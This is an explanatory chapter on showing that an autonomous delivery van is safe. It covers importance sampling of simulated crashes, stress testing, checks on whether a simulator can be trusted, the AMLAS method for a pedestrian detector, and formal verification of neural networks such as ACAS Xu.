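A developer can estimate risk from scenario tests if it knows each scenario's share of real operation and how the tests sampled the cases within each scenario. Those shares change when a town builds a new road or digs up an old one.

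### A billion simulated miles

The simplest way to estimate the van's crash rate in simulation is to copy the town and its traffic, let the simulated van drive around and count the crashes. If the true rate is r crashes per mile, a run of n miles should produce about rn crashes. When crashes are rare and independent, the standard error of that count is √(rn), so the relative error is:

√(rn) / rn = 1 / √(rn)

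For a relative error of 10%, rn must be 100, so the developer needs to observe about 100 crashes. At the target rate of one crash per 10 million miles, that requires a billion miles.

Driving a billion miles at an average of 10 miles per hour takes 100 million hours. Ten thousand simulations running in real time would need nearly 14 months to cover that distance, and the developer would have to repeat them for each new version of the software. Almost all the computing time would be spent simulating miles in which nothing happens.

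### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then corrects the result for having done so. Let P(x) be the real probability of situation x, and let C(x) be 1 if the van crashes in it and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate is the sum of P(x) × C(x) over all situations. If the simulator instead produces each situation with probability q(x), the developer can multiply and divide by q(x) without changing the sum:

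crash rate = Σ P(x) × C(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x) / q(x)] × C(x)

The ratio P(x) / q(x) is the *weight* of situation x. The developer draws n situations using the simulator's probabilities, adds up the weights of those that end in a crash, and divides by n.

Suppose the van can have a serious-injury crash in only one way, when somebody steps out very close to it. This happens in 1 mile out of 100,000, and 1 time in 100 the person is seriously hurt. The crash rate is then exactly the target, one per 10 million miles. The developer sets the simulator to produce a close step-out in every second mile:

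| Situation in one mile | Real probability | Probability in the simulator | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody steps out very close | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.00002 |
| Nobody does | 0.99999 | 0.5 | About 2 |

The 20,000 simulated miles include about 10,000 close step-outs and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00002, so the estimated rate is 100 × 0.00002 / 20,000 = 0.0000001 crashes per mile, or one crash per 10 million miles. Without the weights, the developer would have reported one crash every 200 miles. The weighted estimate has the same 10% standard error as a billion miles of plain simulation, with a fifty-thousandth of the distance.

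The method still depends on knowing how often events happen on real roads. If people step into the road three times as often as the developer believes, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, however many miles the simulator runs.

A poor choice of simulator probabilities can do more damage. Suppose there is a second danger, a cyclist riding up beside the van as it pulls in to the kerb. Each danger occurs once per 100,000 miles and leads to a serious injury 1 time in 200, so each accounts for half of the van's crash rate. The engineers assume the van can easily detect cyclists, so they keep the step-outs at one every two miles but reduce cyclist encounters to one per million miles.

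In 20,000 simulated miles, there are about 50 crashes with pedestrians and almost certainly none with cyclists. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00002 / 20,000, or one crash per 20 million miles, with an apparent standard error of 14%. This is half the true rate because it leaves out crashes with cyclists.

About one such study in 10,000 would include a crash with a cyclist. That crash would have a weight of 0.00001 / 0.000001 = 10, which would raise the estimate to one crash every 2,000 miles. The method is "unbiased", meaning that the average estimate over all possible studies is correct. But a developer carries out one study, and would nearly always conclude that the van was twice as safe as it is. If the simulator never produced cyclists, the average would also be wrong.

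### Simulated traffic that causes trouble

In real traffic, danger develops over many seconds and from the actions of many road users, so engineers can't set the simulator's probabilities by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to set them, using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from a numerical reward. Learning from ordinary traffic is very slow because few moments affect whether a crash happens. They therefore removed the uncritical moments from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is why they called the method "dense". They tested a real automated vehicle on tracks with simulated traffic around it, and reported that the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with natural traffic.

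Feng and Liu are also among the researchers behind the 2026 behavioural assessment, which has two tests. The first resembles a driving test and covers the 14 skills. The second, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates a crash rate by importance sampling. Liu and colleagues explain its design in *Part I* of the study (2026):

1. **Build natural traffic.** Simulated drivers behave as drivers do in recorded data.
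2. **Add human error.** At any moment, a simulated driver may overlook one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. The researchers adjust how often this happens until the types of crash match real statistics.
3. **Find the most threatening vehicle.** For each possible manoeuvre by a nearby vehicle, the program multiplies its natural probability by the chance that it would cause a crash. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger.
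4. **Make its dangerous manoeuvres more likely.** The other vehicles continue to drive naturally.
5. **Correct the result.** The weight of a whole drive is the product of the ratios P/q at every step.

Researchers tested Autoware.Universe, a free driving system popular in research, in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. They published the results in October.

The system passed 6 of the 14 skills. Each skill had between 33 and 99 test cases, each run three times, and a single collision meant failing the skill. Under this strict rule, the system failed both at avoiding people who crossed the road away from a crossing, where it collided in 79% of runs, and at turning left across traffic, where it collided in 2.6%. It never hit a pedestrian at a marked crossing or a car that cut in, and it always obeyed the traffic light.

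The 95% confidence that Liu and colleagues attach to a pass depends on the assumption that a vehicle that passes one case is certain to pass similar cases. They define "similar" more narrowly for harder cases. It is uncertain whether a learned component behaves this consistently.

In the Driving Intelligence Test, the system drove about 3,500 laps and crashed an estimated once every 332 miles. Average human drivers in Michigan crash about once every 333,000 miles, so the system's crash rate was roughly a thousand times higher. The test also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, the system sometimes planned a new path around another car and then got stuck, a fault its developers have since fixed. It also stopped at green lights for cars facing a red one, because it didn't account for traffic lights when predicting what those cars would do.

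These results show that the test can detect a driver that crashes often, but they are weaker evidence that it could measure the low crash rate of a safe one. At one crash every 332 miles, plain simulation would reach a 10% standard error in about 33,000 miles, so this example hardly needed importance sampling. The van's target crash rate is about 30,000 times lower. Step 3 also uses a model of a human driver to predict which manoeuvres would cause a crash. If an automated vehicle fails where people find the driving easy, the simulator will not produce that situation more often, just as the engineers in the earlier example neglected the cyclists.

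The simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in the real data. This match is weaker evidence of the simulator's accuracy than it appears, because the researchers had tuned the simulated drivers' errors to reproduce crash statistics. A fairer check would compare the simulator with data not used in the tuning, such as crashes in another city.

The test's largest limitation is that it leaves out perception. The driving system received the true position of every object instead of camera images. A van that overlooks one pedestrian in a hundred would still be given the position of every pedestrian in this test. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest adding simulated sensor data.

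The study also tested two real cars on a track. One, a Tesla, passed all ten of its cases, which involved a dummy car and a dummy child. Ten passes are very little evidence, because a car that failed a quarter of such cases would still have about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row. The Tesla ran software version 12.5.5, which already appears in the study's first version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), so the result is weak evidence about current Teslas.

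### Finding failures without measuring their rate

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it in the 2010s to test a collision avoidance system for aircraft. A reinforcement learning program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise and the movements of other aircraft. The program is rewarded for causing a collision and penalised for using unlikely disturbances, so over many attempts it learns to cause collisions through likely ones.

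This helps engineers decide what to work on. For example, they may find that the most likely route to a crash is a pedestrian who hesitates, steps back and then steps out again. But if the search causes 400 crashes in 1,000 attempts, the 40% rate measures how good the search program has become at causing crashes. It does not measure how often the van would crash in the town.

The crash rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failure sequences, but the search looks only for the most likely one. Even if that sequence has a known probability of, say, one in a trillion, there might be ten similar ones or ten million, so its probability alone doesn't give the crash rate. If the search finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have stopped too early.

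### Do hard scenarios find the faults that matter?

Many companies prefer scenario-based testing because difficult situations should reveal more faults per test. Zhao and colleagues question whether this approach makes vehicles safer. They cite a study of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix hundreds of these and barely change the failure rate. Random testing finds fewer faults, but tends to find the ones that users will encounter.

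The simplest model assumes a single fault and a repair that removes it completely. Let q be the probability that the fault causes a failure in a randomly chosen scenario. After t random tests, the chance that none has revealed the fault is (1 − q)ᵗ, so the average probability of failure per scenario after testing and repair is q(1 − q)ᵗ. In scenario-based testing, the chance of missing the fault depends on how many tests fall in the part of the domain where it lies and how often a test there triggers it.

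Suppose the van's developer can afford 10,000 tests and has 100 logical scenarios. Scenario-based testing gives each of them 100 tests. The fault lies in one of them and causes a failure in 1% of its cases:

| The faulty scenario's share of real driving | Probability of failure per scenario | Chance that random tests find the fault | Chance that scenario-based tests find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1% | 63% |
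| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 63% |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 500 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Scenario-based testing devotes 1 in 100 tests to the faulty scenario, so it does better than random testing when that scenario is rarer than 1 in 100 and worse when it is more common. The loss can be much larger than the gain. In the top row, random testing leaves an average failure probability of 0.99 per million, and scenario-based testing leaves 0.37 per million. In the bottom row, random testing leaves practically none, and scenario-based testing leaves 730 per million.

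Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. The result depends on where the faults are, which the developer doesn't know beforehand. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that more than 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. Nearly all driving is ordinary, so this doesn't mean that ordinary driving is riskier per mile, but it is a good reason not to test only unusual hazards.

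The model makes both methods look more effective than they are, because it leaves out the new faults that real repairs can introduce. Even so, the example supports using chosen scenarios to look for rare faults, and random ones to catch common faults and estimate the remaining risk.

That estimate is also the only sound basis for deciding when to stop testing. A developer who stops at 100% coverage, or after a month without a new failure, doesn't know the remaining risk. The test-length formula from road testing also applies to random scenarios. The van would have to pass 300 million of them in a row to show with 95% confidence that it meets its target. At ten scenarios per mile, that equals the 30 million miles required in road testing. Simulation makes that many tests feasible, but they count as evidence only if a simulated pass means the real van would have passed too.

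### Establishing simulation credibility

*Simulation credibility* is how much one can justifiably trust simulated results to predict real ones for a stated purpose. The purpose matters because a simulator that predicts braking distances accurately may be useless for testing whether a camera can detect a child in the rain.

A simulator for the van contains at least three kinds of model, and each can be wrong in its own way:

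- **Sensor models** produce the camera images and radar signals. A clean simulated street has no dirt on the lens and no low sun reflected from a wet road, so the network may do better there than outside. It may also make mistakes that only simulated images cause.
- **The vehicle model** predicts how the van moves. Suppose it assumes the usual half-second delay before the brakes act, and the real delay is 0.6 seconds. At 7.5 metres per second, the van then needs 10.1 metres to stop instead of 9.4. If somebody steps out 10 metres ahead, the simulated van stops and the real one hits them, though only at walking pace.
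- **Road-user models** control the pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. If simulated pedestrians always look before crossing, the van will seem safer than it is.

Coley, Fulker and McConachie (2019), in *Simulation-Based Autonomous Systems Testing*, identified sensors, the physical surroundings and human behaviour as the hardest things to model. They recommended developing any simulator used for certification as carefully as other safety-critical software, and showing that its results agree statistically with real observations. Careful development can't replace this comparison, because a correctly written program can still rely on a wrong assumption about pedestrians.

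### An unmanned aircraft that turned too quickly

*Towards Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Formal Model Checking and Simulation*, a Liverpool study by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, shows how such a comparison can find a mistake. The study examined a program that steers an unmanned aircraft away from an oncoming one. British rules required the two aircraft to stay at least 500 feet apart.

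They used model checking, which explores every state that a program can reach in a model of its surroundings. A simulator runs one case at a time and can miss a case that fails. Model checking can prove that no such case exists, though the proof applies only to the model. In this model, the aircraft detected the other one at 20,000 feet, turned right, and came no closer than 1,129 feet. They then varied the detection range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the aircraft obeyed the rule at every range.

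In a detailed flight simulator, the same manoeuvre brought the aircraft within 820 feet of each other, 309 feet closer than in the model. The researchers found that the modelled aircraft changed direction instantly, whereas the simulated one turned gradually, at 0.83 degrees per second. When they added this turn rate to the model, its closest approach fell to 929 feet, 109 feet more than in the simulator. They repeated the proof, and the aircraft still obeyed the 500-foot rule.

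The original error did not affect the conclusion, because both results were above the required 500 feet. If the rule had required 1,000 feet, the first model would have supported a false proof of safety for an aircraft that broke the rule in the flight simulator. The remaining 109-foot error is also an overestimate, so a safety case should subtract at least 109 feet from the model's results.

This example is much easier than the van. The researchers studied one oncoming aircraft at a constant height, a sensor that always worked, and a program of hand-written rules. A later paper, *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), lists 23 properties that engineers could check this way, but all are about rules of the air and good airmanship, and none is about recognising an object in an image. The researchers also compared two computer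 models with each other. If the simulated aircraft turned faster than a real one in both models, the results could have matched perfectly and still been wrong.

### Paired runs and error bounds

The van's developer can compare the simulator with reality using a *paired run*. Engineers test the van on the track, measure everything that might affect the result, such as speed, light and grip, and then reproduce the test in simulation. The difference between the two results is the simulator's error for that case.

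Paired runs can bound the simulator's error in a measurement such as stopping distance. Suppose engineers make 59 paired runs, chosen at random from the conditions in the domain, and the real van never needs more than 0.4 metres beyond the simulated distance. If more than 5% of all cases had a larger error, the chance of seeing none in 59 runs would be below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. The developer can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the simulator understates the distance by more than 0.4 metres in at most 5% of cases. The simulated van stops with 0.6 metres to spare, which is enough to cover an error of 0.4 metres.

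Comparing overall failure rates is less demanding and less informative. Zhao and colleagues work through an example in which "failure" means a near miss, and the simulated rate should be within 2 percentage points of the real one with 95% confidence:

| Step | Near misses | Rate | Confidence that the difference is under 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real driving | 17 in 500 scenarios | 3.4% | – |
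| First simulation | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| More runs of the same simulator | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | Just over 95% |

They then imagine 50,000 runs of the improved simulator with 1,415 near misses, a rate of 2.83% (95% interval 2.69% to 2.98%). This interval applies only to the simulated rate. The simulator could be off by up to 2 percentage points and still pass the check, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%, and running the simulator for longer would not narrow that range.

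The approach does not work for serious crashes. A tolerance of 2 percentage points is two million times the van's target of one failure per 100 million scenarios. In 500 real scenarios, the van would almost certainly have no serious crashes, and neither would the simulated van, so the two rates would match exactly and the developer would have learned almost nothing. Zhao and colleagues therefore say that a developer also needs evidence about the physical models and the care taken in building them.

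A simulator can also match the real failure rate while getting the individual failures wrong. Suppose the van brakes late in 10 of 200 track tests and in 10 of the 200 matching simulations. If only 2 of the track failures also appear in their matching simulations, the simulator missed 8 real failures and predicted 8 that did not happen. The developer should count these two kinds of error separately and set a much stricter limit on missed failures, because a missed failure may injure someone, whereas a false one wastes some engineering time.

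### Credibility under the UN rules

The new UN rules on automated driving, which UNECE (2026), the UN's economic commission for Europe, adopted in June as Regulation 185, have a parallel global technical regulation. Both require manufacturers to support their safety claims with credible tests. rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, from a company that sells driving simulators, describes what the draft of the global regulation demanded. For the van, the procedure would be roughly this:

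1. **State the scope.** The developer describes each *toolchain*, the set of connected programs and models that produces a simulated result, and says what it is suitable for. One might be valid for braking on wet roads and unsuitable for testing cameras in low sun.
2. **List the weaknesses.** These include its limitations, assumptions and sources of uncertainty.
3. **Estimate the numerical error.** A simulator that updates the van's position ten times a second, for example, can be wrong by up to 0.75 metres at 7.5 metres per second if it records only the latest position.
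4. **Compare it with physical tests.** The developer has to explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results.
5. **Let the assessor probe it.** Guidance that GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, has published allows an assessor to request more evidence and vary the scenarios, as long as the toolchain can handle the changes.

According to the European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), assessors may also run their confirmatory tests virtually, but these tests too should stay within the toolchain's capabilities. UNECE's *Proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139* (2026) would add an explicit requirement to document each toolchain's scope and limitations.

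The emphasis on scope is sensible because it prevents a developer from validating a simulator on easy cases and then using it for hard ones. But the procedure leaves much to judgement. UNECE's *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* records a March meeting at which a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass or fail limits. The van's developer must therefore argue that an error of 0.4 metres is small enough, and the assessor must decide whether to agree.

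### What no number of runs can reveal

A developer can list only the limitations that somebody has noticed. Suppose the van's network sometimes misses people who have the low sun behind them, and this causes 0.05 serious-injury crashes per million miles, half of what the target allows. The simulator's sun never dazzles the camera, so these crashes can't occur in it. All other causes together produce 0.08 crashes per million miles, and the simulator reproduces those perfectly. The van's true rate is 0.13, which is above the target of 0.10:

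| Simulated miles | Expected crashes | Estimated crashes per million miles (95% interval) | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 | 0.062–0.098 | 0.13 |
| 100 billion | 8,000 | 0.078–0.082 | 0.13 |
| 10 trillion | 800,000 | 0.0798–0.0802 | 0.13 |

If the simulator models low sun incorrectly, more runs make the developer more confident in a wrong estimate of how often the van fails. Importance sampling would reach the same wrong estimate in fewer runs, and a search for failures would miss those that low sun causes.

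Only evidence from outside the simulator can reveal the omission. Waiting for a crash would be dangerous and slow. The van would have to drive 60 million real miles for a 95% chance of having one of this type. Missed detections are much more common than crashes, because most of the people the network misses stay on the pavement. If 1 in 1,000 missed people steps out in front of the van, and 1 in 10 of those is seriously injured, the network misses 10,000 people for every such crash, or one person every 2,000 miles. Fifty vans with safety drivers cover 4,000 miles a day, so the developer could expect to find about two missed people a day by checking the network's output against a second type of sensor, or against what human reviewers find in the recordings.

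## Producing evidence about the learned component

Under the van's safety argument, its detector may miss at most 1 in 10,000 of the people who step out in front of it. To support that figure, the developer needs evidence of what the detector's neural network learned from, how well it performs on new images, and whether it performs as well inside the van.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York, is a method for producing evidence about a learned component and building a safety case from it. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six stages. AMLAS mainly suits components that learn from labelled examples and don't change after training.

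| Stage | Question about the van's detector | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | What must it do for the van to be safe? | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Requirements | How well must the network perform, and in which conditions? | Measurable targets and expert reviews of them |
| 3. Data | Do the images represent the van's streets and the people in them? | Data requirements, checks and collection records |
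| 4. Training | Why did the developer choose this network? | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Does it meet the targets on images not used in development? | Independent test results and, sometimes, proofs |
| 6. Deployment | Does it still meet them inside the van? | Tests on the van's own computer |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. The team published the entire safety case for SMIRK's detector, so outsiders can check the numbers.

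The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued ISO/PAS 8800, its guidance on AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and Paterson and colleagues list it among the documents that AMLAS has supported.

### Requirements for the detector

In stage 1, engineers work out what the component must do for the vehicle to be safe. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a stop-sign detector. Its developer takes the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles, divides it by the number the car passes in that distance, and allows for the many video frames that show each sign. The detector must therefore recognise stop signs in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of them.

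If testers count all the frames together, a detector that never registers one sign in twenty could still score 95%. The van's requirement should therefore count people instead of frames. It should also state how soon the detector must register each person. At 7.5 metres per second, the van stops with about 0.6 metres to spare when somebody steps out 10 metres ahead. If its camera takes ten images a second, every missed image uses up 0.75 metres:

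| Images missed before the first detection | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | The van stops in time |
| 1 | It hits the person at 1.1 metres per second (4 km/h) |
| 2 | It hits the person at 3.0 metres per second (11 km/h) |
| 5 | It hits the person at 5.6 metres per second (20 km/h) |

Missing a person in one image does little harm, but missing them in several in a row is dangerous. A suitable requirement would be that the detector registers each person by the second image, with at most 1 exception in 10,000 people.

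In stage 2, engineers turn such requirements into targets for the network. Performance targets set how often it must be right, and robustness targets list the conditions in which it must stay that accurate, such as four levels of rain. SMIRK's detector, for example, had to find pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in simulation that it was adequate, which is a weaker basis than calculating the figure from a target crash rate.

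### Showing that the data are good enough

The training images take the place of a specification that nobody could write, so stage 3 sets requirements for the images. AMLAS groups these requirements under four properties.

**Relevance** means that the data resemble what the component will meet in use. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the developer has to remove signs that British roads don't have. The images were also taken with a different camera from the car's, so the developer has to show that the two cameras produce comparable images. The van's developer would need images taken from the van's camera height, on streets like those in its domain.

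**Completeness** means that the data cover all the conditions that matter. Paterson and colleagues list six for stop signs: rain, fog, the angle of glare, ambient light, how much of the sign is hidden, and damage to it. Each condition has three or four values, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of signs in one combination, the developer needs 299 independent images without a miss. Testing all 1,728 combinations would take about 517,000 images. Some combinations can't occur, but others are rare and hard to photograph. In the example, the developer has too few images of heavy rain and adds artificial ones, which need the same justification as any other simulated evidence.

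**Balance** concerns how many examples there are of each type. Borg and colleagues compared the pedestrians in their data with Swedish accident statistics:

| Group | Share of Sweden's population | Share of pedestrian deaths | Share of SMIRK's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children and young adults (under 20) | 23% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men | 39% | 57% | 50% |
| Women | 38% | 31% | 37.5% |

The data set was meant to match the demographics of the people killed, but the share of women was then raised to avoid a bias against them. The percentages look reasonable, but the simulator offered only eight human figures, and one boy represented all children. An assessor can therefore learn almost nothing from the data set about how children vary, even if the proportion of children is right.

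**Accuracy** means the labels are right. SMIRK's rules required each box to enclose the whole pedestrian and to be at most 10% larger than necessary. The simulator drew the boxes automatically, but people would have to label the van's street images, and their mistakes limit what a test can prove. Suppose a test set contains 100,000 labelled people, of whom the van's detector is allowed to miss 10. If the labellers overlooked another 100, mostly small or half hidden, the network may well have missed the same ones. It could then pass with 10 recorded misses when it had actually missed 110 people.

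The data also need enough examples of things that aren't pedestrians. Real streets already contain bins, statues and posters, but developers have to add such objects to a simulated scene. SMIRK's detector learned to tell people from simple geometric shapes only after its developers added images of cylinders to the training data.

Finally, the developer divides the data into sets for training, internal tests and verification. Neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so splitting them at random would put near-copies of the training images into the test data. Borg and colleagues also used different people for training and for the final test. The network learned from two men and a woman in casual or office clothes, and the final test used a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

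### Choosing a network

During stage 4, the developer trains many candidate networks and records the reason for each decision. Some of these decisions affect safety directly. SMIRK's detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and its developers chose to accept scores above 0.448 because that kept false detections within their limit. With a lower threshold, the detector would have missed fewer people but caused more needless braking. If the van's developer changed the threshold after testing, the test results would no longer apply.

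### What test-set accuracy can prove

Suppose that in stage 5 the detector misses 2% of the people in the verification set. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far this figure is likely to be from the true one. For n independent samples, the chance that the estimate is wrong by more than ε is at most:

2 × e^(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to 5% and solving for n gives the number of samples needed for 95% confidence:

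n = ln(40) / (2ε²) ≈ 1.84 / ε²

An estimate within 1 percentage point (ε = 0.01) takes about 18,400 samples. An estimate within 0.01 of a percentage point takes about 184 million, because 100 times the precision requires 10,000 times the data. The van is allowed at most 1 miss in 10,000, which is 0.01 of a percentage point.

Because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, it requires more test data than necessary when errors are rare. The developer can instead use the test-length formula from road testing. If the detector misses none of 30,000 independently sampled people, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000.

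Finding 30,000 people who step out in front of the van would take 30 million miles. The van passes many more people on the pavement, and at 20 a mile it would reach 30,000 in 1,500 miles. But many would be the same residents on different days, and the safety case would also need to claim that the detector registers people stepping out between parked vehicles as reliably as people on an open pavement. That claim is doubtful, because SMIRK's network missed the pedestrian in only 0.18% of images within 50 metres, but in 16% of those where the pedestrian was partly outside the picture.

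Trying many networks on the same test images also weakens the result. If the developer tests 1,000 candidates and keeps the best, its score may be partly due to luck. For the estimate to hold for all 1,000 at once, the 2 in Hoeffding's formula becomes 2,000, and an estimate accurate to within 1 percentage point takes 53,000 samples instead of 18,400. This is one reason to keep the verification set away from the people who train the network. Engineers from a separate company ran SMIRK's final tests.

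A *generalisation bound* is a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on the data used to assess it. In theory, a developer can also calculate one from the training images, if the calculation accounts for every network that training could have produced. SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million weights. Even if each weight could take only 256 values, there would be 256^7,500,000 possible networks, and the same formula would require about 208 billion independent images to give a bound of 1 percentage point. Researchers have found tighter bounds, but a separate test set usually gives a much more useful one.

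All these results depend on the test resembling real operation. Under AMLAS, the verification set is deliberately filled with difficult cases, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. As with difficult driving scenarios, the developer also needs a random sample of ordinary encounters to estimate how often the detector fails in the town.

### Errors that come together

The developer can't multiply the error probabilities for separate frames, because the network may miss the same person every time. If it misses a person in 1 image in 1,000, multiplying gives a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of missing someone in ten consecutive images. But if a dinosaur costume causes the network to miss a child in one image, it may cause the same error in all ten.

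Suppose the network always misses 1 person in 2,000 because of how they look, and randomly misses everyone else in 1 image in 2,000. Its overall error rate is 1 image in 1,000. Its chance of missing a person completely is about 1 in 2,000, five times what the van's safety argument allows.

SMIRK's results show how strongly errors can cluster. The network alone missed about 0.13% of the images within 80 metres. If its errors had been independent, it would have missed two or more images in about 0.002% of five-image sequences. It did so in 0.13%, roughly 75 times as often.

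SMIRK also has an anomaly detector, a second network that rejects images unlike the training data. It cut the false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. Of the 2,762 extra misses over all distances, 2,546 were of the construction worker. The training data contained nobody in work clothes, so a plausible explanation is that the detector rejected the worker as unfamiliar.

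With the anomaly detector, the share of sequences with two or more misses rose to 2.3%. Borg and colleagues recorded this as a pass because they applied a limit of 3% when reporting their results. But their written requirement allowed two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, so the component failed it.

Nearly all of the 208,884 images in SMIRK's verification set show one of the same three people. The images are therefore not independent, as they would need to be for a set of this size to give an accuracy of 0.3 percentage points. They provide good evidence about distances and walking directions but very little about human appearance.

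### What formal verification proves

Formal verification can prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody has tested. An engineer has to specify the network, the region and the property to prove. A common property is *local robustness*, for example that the network still reports a pedestrian in a given image if the brightness of every pixel changes by at most one step.

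Many networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs and replace any negative result with zero, so each unit is either on or off. If we fix which units are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and a program can calculate its lowest possible score exactly. The difficulty is that 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns, although a good program can rule out most of them without checking each one.

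Faster methods track only the range of values that each unit can produce. Suppose a tiny network has one input p, a brightness between 0.4 and 0.6, and reports a pedestrian if its score is above 0.1:

| Part of the network | Formula | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Unit a | p, or 0 if p is negative | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Unit b | p − 0.2, or 0 if that is negative | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Score | a − b | 0 to 0.4 |

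The range for the score extends below 0.1, so the fast method can't prove that the network always reports a pedestrian. The exact method can, because both units are on for every permitted p and the score is always p − (p − 0.2) = 0.2. The fast method doesn't account for a and b rising and falling together. Any property it proves is true, but it sometimes fails to prove properties that hold.

### The ACAS Xu networks

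The best-known example of neural network verification is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the best advice for each combination of positions and speeds and stored it in a table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani et al., 2026) reports that the table exceeds 2 gigabytes even after being reduced by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained small networks to reproduce the table.

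In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a program they used to prove ten properties of early versions of these networks. One property was that the network advises a sharp right turn when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. Each network had only five inputs and 300 units. The computing time grew exponentially with the size of the network. In a later comparison of methods for collision avoidance, none was both complete and able to handle large networks.

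Christensen and colleagues instead test networks exhaustively on two simplified systems inspired by ACAS Xu. They run the network at every point on a grid of situations and compare each answer with the original table. Networks with three to five hidden layers of about 50 to 100 units were right for at least 97% of the points. The correct answers for the other points go into a small correction table, which the aircraft consults first. The combined system is correct at every grid point and takes up between a tenth and a thousandth of the original table's space.

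This is very strong evidence, but the check doesn't cover situations between the grid points. An earlier study did cover them, by dividing the situations into 304,000 boxes and using proofs that hold throughout a box, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds. The tables for the full collision avoidance systems are up to 10,000 times larger than those Christensen and colleagues compressed.

### What size of network can engineers verify now?

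*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes formal verification as intractable for networks of more than a few thousand neurons. That is a fair warning about exact proofs over large regions, but too pessimistic about narrow questions. By 2023, programs in the field's annual competition had proved local robustness for some image networks with millions of weights. The practical limit depends on the question as well as the size:

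| Network | What engineers can realistically prove |
|---|---|
| A few numerical inputs and hundreds of units, as in ACAS Xu | Chosen properties over large parts of the operating range |
| Image classifier with up to millions of weights | Unchanged answers under tiny changes to some individual images |
| Detector for whole street scenes | At most, robustness to small changes around chosen images, and no proof for the whole domain |

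Paterson and colleagues likewise conclude that these methods don't yet scale to many of the networks industry uses. Engineers can sometimes choose a more meaningful change than pixel brightness. In the stop-sign example, they model fog as a single number and prove that the network classifies each sign in the verification set correctly up to a certain density. If the modelled fog resembles real fog, an assessor can compare that density with the fog in the car's operating domain.

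### From a proof to a safe van

A local robustness proof covers every variant of an image in which each pixel stays the same or becomes one brightness level lighter or darker. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 3^10,000 such variants, too many to test. But they all look the same to a person. If a pedestrian in the image takes a step, many pixels change by much more than one level, and the proof no longer applies.

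A robustness proof also doesn't show that the network's answer is right. If the network fails to detect the child in the costume, engineers may be able to prove that it will still fail to detect her under every small change of brightness.

The deeper problem is that a pedestrian detector has no specification like the table of correct answers that the ACAS Xu networks are meant to match. Because no table lists every image that contains a pedestrian, engineers can prove only that the detector treats images near a labelled example consistently.

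Even correct answers at every moment don't guarantee a safe journey. In the Liverpool study of an unmanned aircraft, the first proof assumed that the aircraft could turn instantly. A proof about the van's detector would likewise leave out the van's brakes, the road surface and people who step out too close to the van.

### Moving the network into the vehicle

In Stage 6, engineers check that the network still meets its requirements inside the vehicle. Developers often train a network on powerful computers, then store its weights less precisely so that it can run on the vehicle's smaller computer. This can change some outputs, so engineers repeat the verification tests on the vehicle's hardware. A proof about the original network may not hold for the converted one.

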